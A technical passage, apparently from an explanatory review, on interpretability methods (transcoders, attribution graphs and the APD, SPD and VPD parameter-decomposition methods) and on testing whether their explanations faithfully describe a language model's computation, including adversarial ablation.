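The steering results favour the PLT account but are not conclusive, because changing a direction can alter the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use (Makelov et al.). The researchers accept that the CLT could be right here and that the PLT might have invented the intermediate step.

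### Objections to the skipping result

One reader thought the toy example would be more convincing if the CLT gave wrong outputs on new inputs. The simplified lookup table gives a wrong output on (2, −1, 1, 1), where the original network has e = 2 and i = 1. All four latents of the form above are 0 on this input, so the table gives i = 0. One of the researchers welcomed such tests but replied that two programs can agree on every input and still work differently. The reader answered that he cared about unfaithful circuits only when they led to wrong predictions about new inputs. The ablation of e is another reason to care about them, because it changes the network's internals rather than its input.

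Another reader asked whether the circuit matters if a single layer can do the whole task. The researcher answered that a CLT is meant to show how the original network solved the task, which it did in two steps. The same reader suspected that the licence example showed only that the CLT had missed one latent. The researcher agreed that it had, but argued that the loss makes such omissions systematic. That claim needs more than one example, and the team said it was working on others.

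The researchers' preferred remedy is to penalise the length of each layer's decoder separately, so that the penalty for writing to N layers is about N instead of √N. They had not tested it, but a reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active latents were spread across layers. Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. This would prevent long shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, but latents could still skip steps within that range.

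### How faithful Anthropic found its own graphs

Ameisen and colleagues recognised the risk of skipped steps. In the PLT graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and they then reinforce each other. The CLT graph leaves this out, and Ameisen and colleagues note that the CLT is unfaithful to the extent that the model works this way.

The largest cross-layer transcoder tested on the 18-layer model had 10 million latents. On text where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the full replacement model built from this transcoder chose the same token as the original in about 50% of cases. It did better than a replacement model built from per-layer transcoders.

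High agreement on outputs does not establish that the steps match. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time, and concludes that poor transcoders cannot explain why a particular kind of circuit was missing at that scale. But the CLT for the Boolean network gave the right output on every input and still lacked the network's second step.

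Error nodes show how much of a graph remains unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. For one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders (PLTs). On a more lenient measure, which gives credit for partly explained paths, the scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78.

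The replacement score favours short paths. If error nodes supply 20% of the input at every step, a two-step path retains 64% of its influence and a four-step path retains 41%. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can therefore score higher by skipping steps the model actually performs.

In some graphs, error nodes obscure almost all of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. Because attention is frozen, the graphs also can't show why the model attends to a particular earlier word. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt", the graph links the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" without showing why the model attended to it.

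To test whether the graphs describe the original model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated latents and measured the effect on later ones. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. The method guarantees some of this agreement, because the direct effect of one latent on another is a fixed linear calculation once attention is frozen. Agreement on indirect effects, where one latent changes a second, which then changes a third, is more informative.

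They also made the same small changes in the original model and the local replacement model, and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The models diverged further at each layer. Larger dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting the direction of a change and much worse at predicting its size. The results for PLTs were broadly similar, so avoiding cross-layer decoders did not solve this problem.

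Individual predictions were often correct. In the graph for 36 + 59, separate paths calculate the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 made it answer 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

These case studies are fairly lenient tests. The researchers usually changed whole groups of latents, often set them to negative values instead of zero, and tried several ranges of layers before choosing the one with the largest effect. They conclude that their graphs may be accurate at a very coarse level, and that predictions many layers ahead are much less reliable.

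## Splitting the weights themselves, and why a correct sum is not enough

A transcoder replaces a layer with new weights, so it can produce the layer's output by steps the layer does not take. Parameter decomposition splits the model's existing weights and leaves its architecture, including the nonlinear functions, unchanged.

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which treats all of a network's weights as one long vector, θ. It looks for vectors of the same length, called parameter components, that add up to θ. The network should need only a few components on any given input, and each component should be simple.

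### Three losses

Training adjusts the components P₁, P₂ and so on to reduce a weighted sum of three losses. The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the weights and the sum of the components:

‖θ − Σ P_c‖²

The minimality loss compares the model's output on an input x with its output when only a few components are present:

D(f(x | θ), f(x | Σ s_c(x) P_c))

Here s_c(x) is 1 if component c is active on x and 0 otherwise, and D is a measure of distance such as KL divergence. APD treats the components with the highest gradient attribution scores as active.

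The simplicity loss favours active components whose matrices have low rank. A rank-one matrix responds to one direction in its input and produces output along one direction, and a matrix's rank is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. The rank equals the number of nonzero singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along certain perpendicular directions. Gradient descent cannot reduce a count directly, so APD minimises the sum of the singular values, each raised to a power p between 0 and 1. With p = ½, a rank-one matrix with singular values 4 and 0 gives a sum of 2, while a rank-two matrix with singular values 2 and 2 gives 2.83.

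Braun and colleagues derive the minimality and simplicity losses from the principle that the best description is the shortest. With 1,024 components, naming an active one takes 10 bits, and each of its ranks adds α bits. Two rank-one pieces that are always active together take 20 + 2α bits as separate components but 10 + 2α as one, so merging them shortens the description. On an input that uses only one of the pieces, the merged component takes α more bits than that piece would alone. The researcher's choice of α therefore determines how finely the method divides the network. At α = 0 everything merges into the undivided model, and as α grows without limit every component becomes rank one.

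### The remainder trick

On its own, the faithfulness loss excludes nothing. Someone can start with any components at all and add one more:

remainder = θ − (P₁ + P₂ + …)

The components now sum to exactly θ. Braun and colleagues describe a case where the components other than the remainder are expert networks, each good at one of the model's tasks but unrelated to how the model performs it. For each task, the explanation gives the right output with only the matching expert active. The simplicity loss does not penalise the remainder, because it counts only active components.

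The smallest example is the model f(x) = 2x, which has a single weight of 2. Suppose a tool splits this weight into A = 2, B = 2 and C = −2, and declares that only A is active. C is the remainder that repairs the sum. Here is the total weight when A stays in place and the strengths of B and C change:

| Strength of B | Strength of C | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
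| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Removing C alone doubles the output, and removing B alone reduces it to zero. But because B and C always cancel, removing both or shrinking them equally leaves the output unchanged. Anyone who ran only these last two tests would conclude that neither part matters.

### Requiring every partial ablation to work

In an appendix, Braun and colleagues give a stricter definition of an inactive component. Let γ_c(t) be the strength of component c as t goes from 0 to 1. On a monotone ablation path, every strength starts at 1 and never rises, and it ends at s_c, which is 1 for active components and 0 for inactive ones. The condition is that

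f(x | Σ γ_c(t) P_c) ≈ f(x | θ)

at every point on every such path. Monotone paths also appeared in the theory of attribution, but those paths changed the input, whereas these change the weights.

The split into 2, 2 and −2 fails this condition. Suppose x = 1 and A stays at full strength while C falls from 1 to 0, and then B falls from 1 to 0. The condition covers this path because no strength ever rises and only A remains at the end. When C has reached 0 and B is still at 1, the weight is 2 + 2 = 4, so the output is 4 instead of 2.

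The condition amounts to testing every combination of strengths between s_c and 1, because a monotone path can go straight from full strength to any such combination and then straight to the end. In the one-weight model, B and C must therefore each be zero to count as inactive, since otherwise removing the other would reveal an effect.

A tool could also pass the ablation condition by declaring A, B and C all active, because then there is nothing to ablate. The condition therefore has to be combined with the minimality requirement, which favors the split 2, 0, 0 because it needs only one active component.

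APD does not test these paths directly, but its gradient scores would reveal the problem here. The output's gradient with respect to the weight is x, so at x = 1 the estimated effects of A, B and C all have size 2. In deeper networks, the scores have the saturation problem described earlier.

### What the condition leaves undecided

Braun and colleagues do not prove that only one decomposition can meet their requirements. For example, a two-by-two identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, is the sum of a rank-one piece that keeps the horizontal part and another that keeps the vertical part. Two pieces along diagonal directions at right angles to each other would sum to the same matrix. If the model needs both pieces on every input, its behaviour gives no reason to prefer one pair over the other. Merging pieces that are always active together removes this particular ambiguity.

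Redundancy is harder to deal with, because an explanation can leave out half of a mechanism and still pass, as with the circuits that kept only one of two interchangeable heads. Suppose a model outputs min(1, x₁ + x₂), and both inputs are 1. The weight on either input is enough to produce the output of 1. An explanation in which either weight is marked active and the other unused will therefore pass, since every partial ablation of the weight marked unused leaves the output at 1.

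*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) warns that parameter decomposition could lose redundant mechanisms in this way, and describes the problem as unsolved. It also cites a comparison of decompositions of one small language model, made with a later method from different random starting points. On average, the best-matching pieces had a cosine similarity of only 0.48 in the directions they write to and 0.51 in those they read from. These results do not prove that the mechanisms differed, since different pieces can add up to the same larger mechanism, as the identity matrix shows, but they give little reason to treat any individual piece as a unique part of the model.

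### APD on toy networks

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks where they expected to know the right answer. The toy model of superposition takes five inputs, most of them usually zero, compresses them into two numbers, and reconstructs the five. Each input has its own column of weights, which affects the output only when that input is nonzero, so the five columns are the natural mechanisms. APD found all five columns with almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity 0.998), but made them about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could have found at most two pieces.

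The compressed-computation model has 100 inputs and 50 neurons, and is supposed to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each input. APD found components that each implemented the function for one input. As a partial test of the ablation condition, the researchers removed half the components at random. The error usually rose only slightly when they kept the components for the active inputs, but rose a lot when they removed those as well. Some components also partly implemented the function for a second input, so removing them sometimes caused large errors even when they were supposed to be irrelevant. These faults were more common when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

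APD's users must choose in advance how many components to keep. On average, one of the 100 inputs was active at a time. When the researchers kept an average of 1.28 components per input, APD sometimes spread one function over several components. When they kept one, more components implemented two functions.

They also built a network by hand to compute four trigonometric functions, each with its own neurons. In the result they show, the best of many runs, the components mostly separate the four functions, but some contain weights for connections the network does not have. The components still add up to the network's weights, so other components must roughly cancel the invented weights.

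### Learning which pieces can be removed

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced APD's gradient scores with direct ablation. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece measures how much of the direction v_c is present in its input and writes a proportional amount of u_c. A piece is stored as these two vectors, so it takes much less memory than an APD component, which can be as large as the whole network. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a piece needs 2,000 numbers instead of a million. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so SPD can separate features in superposition.

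For every input, SPD gives each piece a causal importance, g_c, between 0 and 1. This is the lowest strength to which the piece can supposedly fall without changing the output. A value of 0.95, for example, means that up to 5% of the piece can go. A small neural network predicts the importance from how strongly the input lies along v_c. SPD then draws a random number r_c between 0 and 1 and multiplies the piece by

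m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c.

A piece with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength. If its importance is 0.6, its strength is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.6 to 1, and if its importance is 0, anywhere from 0 to 1.

SPD keeps APD's faithfulness loss and adds a penalty for any difference between the original output and the output with these random strengths. Randomising every piece at once gives a noisy signal, so another loss randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest of the model intact. A penalty on the importances, Σ |g_c|^p, keeps SPD from assigning high importance to every piece. SPD has no simplicity loss because the pieces are already rank one.

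### Why random strengths approximate the condition

If some permitted combination of strengths changes the output, nearby combinations change it too, because a neural network's output normally varies smoothly with these strengths. Random draws will sometimes land on these combinations, so the average loss will be above zero. An average loss of exactly zero over all possible draws therefore means that every permitted ablation leaves the output unchanged, which is the monotone-path condition.

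In the split of f(x) = 2x, suppose A has an importance of 1 and B and C have an importance of 0. At x = 1, the output is then 2 + 2r_B − 2r_C, and its average squared error is 4 × 1/6, or about 0.67. Training can remove this error by shrinking B and C to zero or by raising their importances to 1, but raising them increases the importance penalty.

In practice the loss is small rather than zero, and the worst error can be large even when the average is small. If we replace B with 100 parts of 0.02 and C with 100 parts of −0.02, removing all the negative parts still raises the weight from 2 to 4. Random draws rarely come close to this because their errors mostly cancel. The average squared error therefore falls to about 0.007, a hundredth of what it was, while the worst squared error is still 4.

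In later work on a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues note that earlier applications of SPD had not measured the effect of adversarially chosen ablations, and they train against such ablations. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that random ablation strengths are still used alongside adversarial ones.

### Where SPD and APD disagree

On the toy models of superposition, SPD was more accurate than APD and needed less tuning. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the true weight columns and the closest pieces, with the ratio of their lengths in brackets. A perfect result would be 1 for both.

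| Toy model | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | 0.998 (0.893) | 1.000 (0.993) |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | 0.996 (0.935) | 1.000 (1.010) |
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions, identity matrix added | Failed | 1.000 (0.992) |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions, identity matrix added | Failed | 1.000 (1.031) |

The added identity matrix tests for feature splitting. Suppose the five compressed inputs are unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. A transcoder could represent the identity matrix with five latents, one for each corner, although the matrix leaves every vector unchanged. Five rank-one pieces could also pass one corner each at full strength, but they would add up to 2.5 times the identity. Shrinking each piece to 40% would correct the sum, but each piece would then pass its own corner at only 40% strength. Adding a remainder of −1.5 times the identity would also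 correct the sum, but removing only that remainder would make the output 2.5 times the correct size.

SPD split the identity matrix into two pieces, the fewest that can add up to it, rather than splitting it by input. Almost all inputs needed both pieces.

APD and SPD gave different answers for the compressed-computation model. Both split the matrix going into the neurons into one component per input. For the matrix coming out of the neurons, APD found about 100 components, but SPD found 50 pieces that were active together on every input, which amounts to a single component. Both sets of components add up to roughly the same weights.

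Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think APD was wrong because it kept an unsuitable number of components. SPD's components matched the neurons' contributions more closely and did not mix the functions of different inputs. But the researchers did not know beforehand which answer to expect. When they set the importance penalty too high, SPD also split the matrix into roughly one component per input. The importances then fell well below 1 and the outputs became less accurate, which is a reason to prefer the single component.

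SPD also handled a version with three layers, 51 neurons and 102 inputs, whereas APD had struggled with anything deeper than two layers. Results for the multilayer models varied with the random starting point.

### A test model that may not do what it was built to do

The compressed-computation model was meant to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, a June 2025 critique, argues that it probably does not. The model's residual stream stores the inputs along random directions that are not quite perpendicular, so a little of each input leaks into the outputs for the others. The neurons can reduce the error by correcting for this leakage.

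The critique separates the leakage from the intended task. The model's advantage over one that handles only 50 of the functions grows with the amount of leakage and disappears when there is none. If the neurons were computing all 100 functions efficiently, the advantage should have remained.

A decomposition can be correct even when researchers have misunderstood the model. But finding one component per input is weaker evidence for APD and SPD if the model does not actually compute one function per input. The toy models of superposition are better tests because researchers can read the expected columns directly from the weights.

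### Small transformers and two sentences in GPT-2

In late 2025, Christensen and Smith extended SPD to attention in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They first had to let SPD's importance predictor use the surrounding tokens. A predictor that sees one token at a time may give both instances of "bank" the same score in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", even though the second probably matters more for what follows "manager".

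They trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on an induction task. A special token appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed its first appearance. SPD recovered the expected two steps. It used a single piece in five of the six attention matrices it decomposed, and 11 in the sixth, which carries the identity of the copied token, one of 128 possible tokens.

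The decomposed model's outputs were almost identical to the original's, but its attention patterns in the first layer were not. The KL divergence between the two models' attention patterns was 0.385 in that layer, compared with 0.002 in the second. The loss covered only the final prediction, so it probably did not constrain attention at irrelevant positions. Even so, someone studying the first layer could not assume that the decomposed model attends to the same tokens as the original.

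Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and found 96 active pieces in total. Two pieces in the first MLP responded only to parts of Bryant's name, and one responded only to "Woods". Suppressing these pieces' directions in the original model made it much less likely to predict the correct sport but had little effect on 100 other facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete.

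Using so few sentences made invented mechanisms a serious risk, because GPT-2 needs only a small part of its weights for two sentences, which leaves many pieces free. Christensen and Smith found that training could write a new mechanism into these pieces, such as one in the last layer that directly produces "golf", and then mark the model's real mechanism as unimportant. The sum constraint does not prevent this, because other pieces can subtract what the new one adds.

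To discourage such shortcuts, they replaced a random selection of layers with decomposed ones and left the others intact. A shortcut cannot rely entirely on a new mechanism in the last layer if that layer is sometimes the original, and the mechanism may also conflict with the original layers before it. This should make shortcuts harder to learn, though the researchers had no known answer for GPT-2 to check the result against.

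Vigouroux and Sharkey identify another problem with using so few examples. A handful of prompts produces activations in only a small part of the space the model normally uses, and nothing constrains the pieces outside it. They decomposed a 12-layer transformer using only the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The pieces reproduced the model's predictions for these prompts, but removing any of them badly disrupted its predictions on other text. By contrast, the effects were narrow in GPT-2, where Christensen and Smith tested a few selected directions on a small set of facts. When Vigouroux and Sharkey also trained on general text, they could remove the resulting pieces with hardly any side effects.

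### Whether mechanisms add up

APD and SPD both assume that a network's mechanisms combine by addition, so that subtracting one from the weights leaves the others working. Braun and colleagues call this assumption parameter linearity. It held approximately in their toy networks and holds in theoretical constructions of networks that compute in superposition. They consider it an open empirical question whether it holds in larger networks.

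An artificial example shows how splitting a weight into a sum could fail. Suppose a single weight of 6 combines two mechanisms, one that doubles its input and another that triples it. Removing the doubling should leave a weight of 3, a reduction of 3. Removing the tripling should leave 2, a reduction of 4. Removing both should leave 1, but subtracting both reductions gives −1. Each combination of mechanisms corresponds to a sensible weight, but giving each mechanism a fixed amount to add or subtract cannot produce all four weights.

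A weaker condition would require only that some setting of the weights exists for each combination of mechanisms. The doubling and tripling account meets this condition, because the weights 6, 3, 2 and 1 all exist. The condition would still exclude the five-latent transcoder for an identity matrix. Removing one latent should block one corner of the pentagon and leave the other four unchanged, but a two-by-two matrix that leaves two of those corners unchanged must leave every vector unchanged.

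The weaker condition is much harder to use in training. If mechanisms add up, a method can remove any combination by subtracting the corresponding components. Otherwise it may need a separate set of weights for each combination, and 20 mechanisms have more than a million combinations.

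## Worst-case ablation in a language model

SPD, the method from Bushnaq and colleagues, ablates pieces at random, so its average error can be close to zero even if some combinations of ablations ruin the output. In April 2026, a team led by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire published a successor, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which searches for the worst combinations. They applied it to every layer of a small language model.

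### Why random ablation can miss a failure

Suppose a model's output collapses only if 20 particular pieces fall below half strength while 20 others stay above it. A random draw meets all 40 conditions about once in a trillion attempts. VPD's training run covered about 13 billion token positions, so one random draw at each position would probably never have triggered the collapse. Even a huge error in that case would hardly change the average over random draws.

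Most failures are less sharply defined, because a partial match usually causes a partial error. Random draws can still make them look harmless, as in the earlier example with 100 small positive parts and 100 small negative ones. Bushnaq and colleagues found this was a serious problem in practice. When they trained on random ablations alone, an adversary could find ablation strengths that made the reconstruction worse than random.

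### How the adversary chooses its ablations

VPD keeps SPD's formula for a piece's strength at each token,

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where g is the piece's causal importance and r is between 0 and 1. SPD draws r at random. VPD also has an adversary that chooses r by gradient ascent:

1. Start with a value of r for every piece.
2. Run the model with the resulting strengths and measure the KL divergence from its original output.
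3. Calculate how the divergence changes with each r, and move each r in the direction that increases it.
4. Reset any r below 0 to 0 and any r above 1 to 1, then repeat from step 2.

Training then adjusts the pieces and their importances to reduce the error that the adversary found.

In the earlier example, the model f(x) = 2x has its weight split into A = 2, B = 2 and C = −2, and only A is marked as important. At x = 1, the squared error is 4(r_B − r_C)², where r_B and r_C are the strengths of B and C. If r_B starts at 0.6 and r_C at 0.5, the error is 0.04 and the gradient is 0.8 for r_B and −0.8 for r_C. Adding half of each gradient to its strength changes r_B to 1 and r_C to 0.1, which raises the error to 3.24. Another step takes r_C to 0 and the error to its maximum of 4, compared with the earlier average of 0.67 for random strengths.

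In evaluation, each batch gets a fresh adversary, which has to use the same r for a given piece on every passage in the batch. Otherwise it could exploit the random noise in a single input, a problem discussed below. In training, VPD saves computation by keeping one set of values from step to step, with a separate r for each position in the batch, and updating it three times per step as new text arrives.

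### The remainder and the five losses

The learned pieces rarely add up to exactly the original weights, so VPD adds a remainder to each weight matrix. To stop the remainder from cancelling out invented pieces, VPD fixes its importance at 0, so both random and adversarial ablations can remove any amount of it. Five losses guide the training:

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the adversary's strengths | 0.5 |
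| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output under random strengths | 0.5 |
| Importance | High importances | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Pieces that are important on many tokens | 0.0001 |
| Remainder size | Large entries in the remainder | 10,000,000 |

The weights differ so much partly because the losses have very different scales. Random ablation is still useful because it keeps training from stalling early and from worsening typical performance to improve the worst case.

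The frequency loss, which SPD did not have, discourages pieces that combine unrelated mechanisms. Suppose one piece is important on 100 tokens, 50 for each of two mechanisms. Splitting it in two leaves the importance loss unchanged, because the new pieces are still important 100 times in total. The frequency loss for a piece that is important on s tokens is proportional to s · log₂(1 + s), so splitting reduces the total from about 666 to 567. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of such mixtures, in which a piece had one function when its activation was positive and another when it was negative. They are not confident that this loss is the best measure of simplicity.

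Preventing strengths from falling below zero also largely stopped SPD from splitting a mechanism when the importance penalty was too high.

### The decomposed model

The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, and was trained on text from the Pile, a large public collection. VPD decomposed the 24 weight matrices in the model's attention layers and MLPs, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 pieces available at the start, 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of those, or 2.1%, had an importance above zero at each token.

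A separate network predicts the importances from the model's activations. Judging by its dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model, and its input is the whole passage, including later tokens. It could in principle compute the answer and encode it in its choice of pieces. Putting the unused pieces back at varying strengths makes that harder, because the output then depends on more than the chosen pieces.

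The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text when researchers leave out the remainder and set the strengths in different ways. The last column compares the decomposed model with the original model at earlier points in its training. For example, 10% means that the decomposed model does as well as the original did after 10% of its training.

| Strengths of the pieces | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
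|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Full strength if importance is above 0, otherwise removed | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Full strength if importance is above 0.1, otherwise removed | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Strength equal to importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Full strength if importance is above 0.5, otherwise removed | 3.02 | 8.0% |

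Small increases in loss correspond to large amounts of training. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents that recovered 10% of the training compute when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They caution that the percentages are comparable only if both original models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

Keeping only the important pieces works less well than using random strengths, partly because VPD never trains on that case directly. The researchers could have made these scores almost perfect by adding it to the training loss, but they chose not to because a decomposition can score well this way without capturing more of the model's computation.

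The decomposition is much less robust to an adversary. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the 160- and 320-step attacks do far more damage than uniform guessing, using only changes that should be harmless if the decomposition is correct. The adversary made the same choices for all 128 passages in the test batch, so noise in a single passage cannot explain this result, although 320 steps may be enough to exploit chance features of the whole batch.

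### The princess and her crown

The model uses hundreds of pieces even on a simple prompt, so Bushnaq and colleagues looked for smaller sets that account for a single prediction. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They kept the pieces fixed and learned new importances for this prompt, trying to use as few pieces as possible while keeping "her" likely. They did this with and without adversarial ablation, then attacked both resulting sets.

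| Pruning method | Pieces | "Her", with strengths equal to importances | "Her", with random strengths | "Her", with adversarial strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused pieces always removed | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial ablation | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two pathways that are easy to understand. In one, two pieces in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess", and two pieces in the last attention layer carry information about gender to "lost". In the other, two pieces in the third layer's MLP detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The same six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost", though its probability is only 0.275 with random strengths.

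The adversary can make "her" almost impossible without changing these six pieces, so this result does not show that the model needs only those six for the task and that the others just interfere. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six pieces make "her" likely but do not suppress other pathways that would predict different words. Pruning with random ablation alone found 14 pieces, but the adversary again pushed the probability of "her" below 0.0005.

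The six pieces do have a role in the model. They correspond almost exactly to the strongest pathways in the 150-piece graph, and removing one of the attention pieces from the original model makes "his" the top prediction. The error in the small explanation is the claim that everything else can be removed.

Bushnaq and colleagues also treat it as a sign of unfaithfulness that the small graphs often score higher than the original model. That argument is weaker, because the 150-piece graph also scores higher, giving "her" a probability of 1.000 compared with the model's 0.586. Both searches rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the model's probability. The adversarial test separates the graphs much more clearly, although only the larger one was trained against this kind of attack.

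Even the larger graph is incomplete, since the adversary lowers the probability of "her" to 0.443. The attack was fairly mild, because it took only four steps and could adjust only the pieces that the original importance network had marked as active on the prompt. The other pieces received random strengths. The researchers needed this limit because, with a single prompt, the adversary doesn't have to use the same choices across several passages.

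They repeated the experiment with "The prince lost his crown", where the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Adversarial pruning kept 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 from the princess graph. Pruning without an adversary again kept six. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with the six pieces from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model uses male pronouns by default.

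### Closing an angle bracket

A second case gives more direct evidence that simple masking can mislead. After `<u, v`, the model gives the closing bracket `>` a probability of 0.547. Adversarial pruning kept 158 pieces, while pruning without an adversary kept 14.

The researchers then removed the pieces in the 158-piece graph that write the output of the second attention layer, and compared the effect on the original model with the effect on the graph:

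| Where the researchers removed the pieces | Probability of `>` afterwards |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.015 |
| Graph, with strengths equal to importances | About 1.000 |
| Graph, with adversarial strengths | 0.021 |

With simple masking, the attention layer seems unnecessary, although the original model depends on it. The adversarial test gives nearly the same result as the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects much of the research that finds circuits by masking. Their two case studies do not show how common the problem is, but they give a reason to doubt circuit scores that rely on a single way of removing the other parts.

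### Why complete robustness is too much to ask

A test with an unlimited adversary would reject some good explanations. In theoretical models of superposition, a network contains more circuits than neurons, and the unused circuits still add a little noise. Suppose there are 10,000 unused circuits, and each adds 0.001 or −0.001 at random. Most of this noise cancels, leaving a total of about 0.1 (0.001 × √10,000). But an adversary could remove the roughly 5,000 circuits with negative noise and keep the others, raising the total to about 5.

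No circuit in this example does anything useful on the input. To pass a worst-case test, an explanation would still have to list thousands of these circuits, just because an adversary could arrange their noise.

This is why the adversary has to share its choices across a batch. If the noise on 128 inputs is unrelated, a circuit that adds positive noise on one input will add negative noise on about half of the others. The adversary could choose circuits whose noise is positive slightly more often than negative, but this would push all the outputs in the same direction by only about 0.35 on average. Sharing choices would not protect an invented piece that distorts most inputs in the same way.

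Bushnaq and colleagues defend the limit by considering how people would use a decomposition. Someone who wanted to remove a model's knowledge of biology would turn down the relevant pieces for every input. That choice is unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated sentence, and if it did, the damage would affect only that sentence. They accept that the noisy circuits are slightly involved in the output, so an explanation that leaves them out is mostly but not completely faithful.

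### Joining explanations together

The main reason to require robustness is that it allows researchers to combine explanations of individual inputs. Suppose the pieces in a set S₁ explain the output on x₁, and those in S₂ explain the output on x₂. If unused pieces really are harmless at any strength, adding the rest of S₂ to S₁ will not change the output on x₁:

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

The same is true for x₂. Researchers could therefore combine explanations of single sentences into an account of a skill such as closing brackets, and eventually of the whole model.

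An explanation that memorises answers cannot be combined in this way. It might have a separate invented component for each training input, with a remainder to correct the sum. In the split of f(x) = 2x above, A could be used for one input and B for another. Each works alone, but together they give a weight of 4 instead of 2.

Combining explanations doesn't require robustness to every possible attack, because the union of S₁ and S₂ is one particular combination that nobody chose to do damage. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring enough robustness to make failure unlikely for any ablation researchers would realistically perform. They admit that this answer is not fully satisfying and that they do not know whether their current decomposition meets the standard.

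In the table above, the loss is 0.23 higher than the original model's with only the important pieces at each token, and 0.01 higher with all the pieces present. Combined explanations fall between these extremes, so a direct test would be to join the explanations of more and more inputs and measure the error at each stage. The researchers propose something similar for training, with an adversary that focuses on groups of pieces that are important for other inputs in the batch.

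### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLPs at once. At a given level of sparsity, VPD raised the model's loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did. This was true for all three measures of sparsity: active parts per module, active parts per MLP and active parameters.

The comparison favours VPD because VPD is trained to reproduce the model's final output, whereas transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each layer's output. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared. In one matched test, a per-layer transcoder with 16 active latents raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

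But the transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained on the original model's activations at each layer, and others on activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. The table shows how much each method raised the loss.

| Method | Reading original activations | Reading activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | As little as 0.18 | About 2.9–3.5 |
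| Per-layer transcoders trained on activations with errors | About 1.6–2.2 | As little as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

A transcoder that copied its MLP's computation perfectly would do equally well in both conditions. Transcoders trained with earlier errors had learned to compensate for them, which no layer of the original model does. This is another example of invented structure improving a score. VPD was more stable partly because its masked training runs had already exposed it to similar conditions, but it also kept the model's own architecture.

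The researchers also tested for feature splitting by giving each method more capacity. As the number of available pieces grew eightfold, VPD continued to use between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the transcoders used nearly all the latents they were given. In per-layer transcoders, 57% of latents from a small dictionary had more than one match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's pieces.

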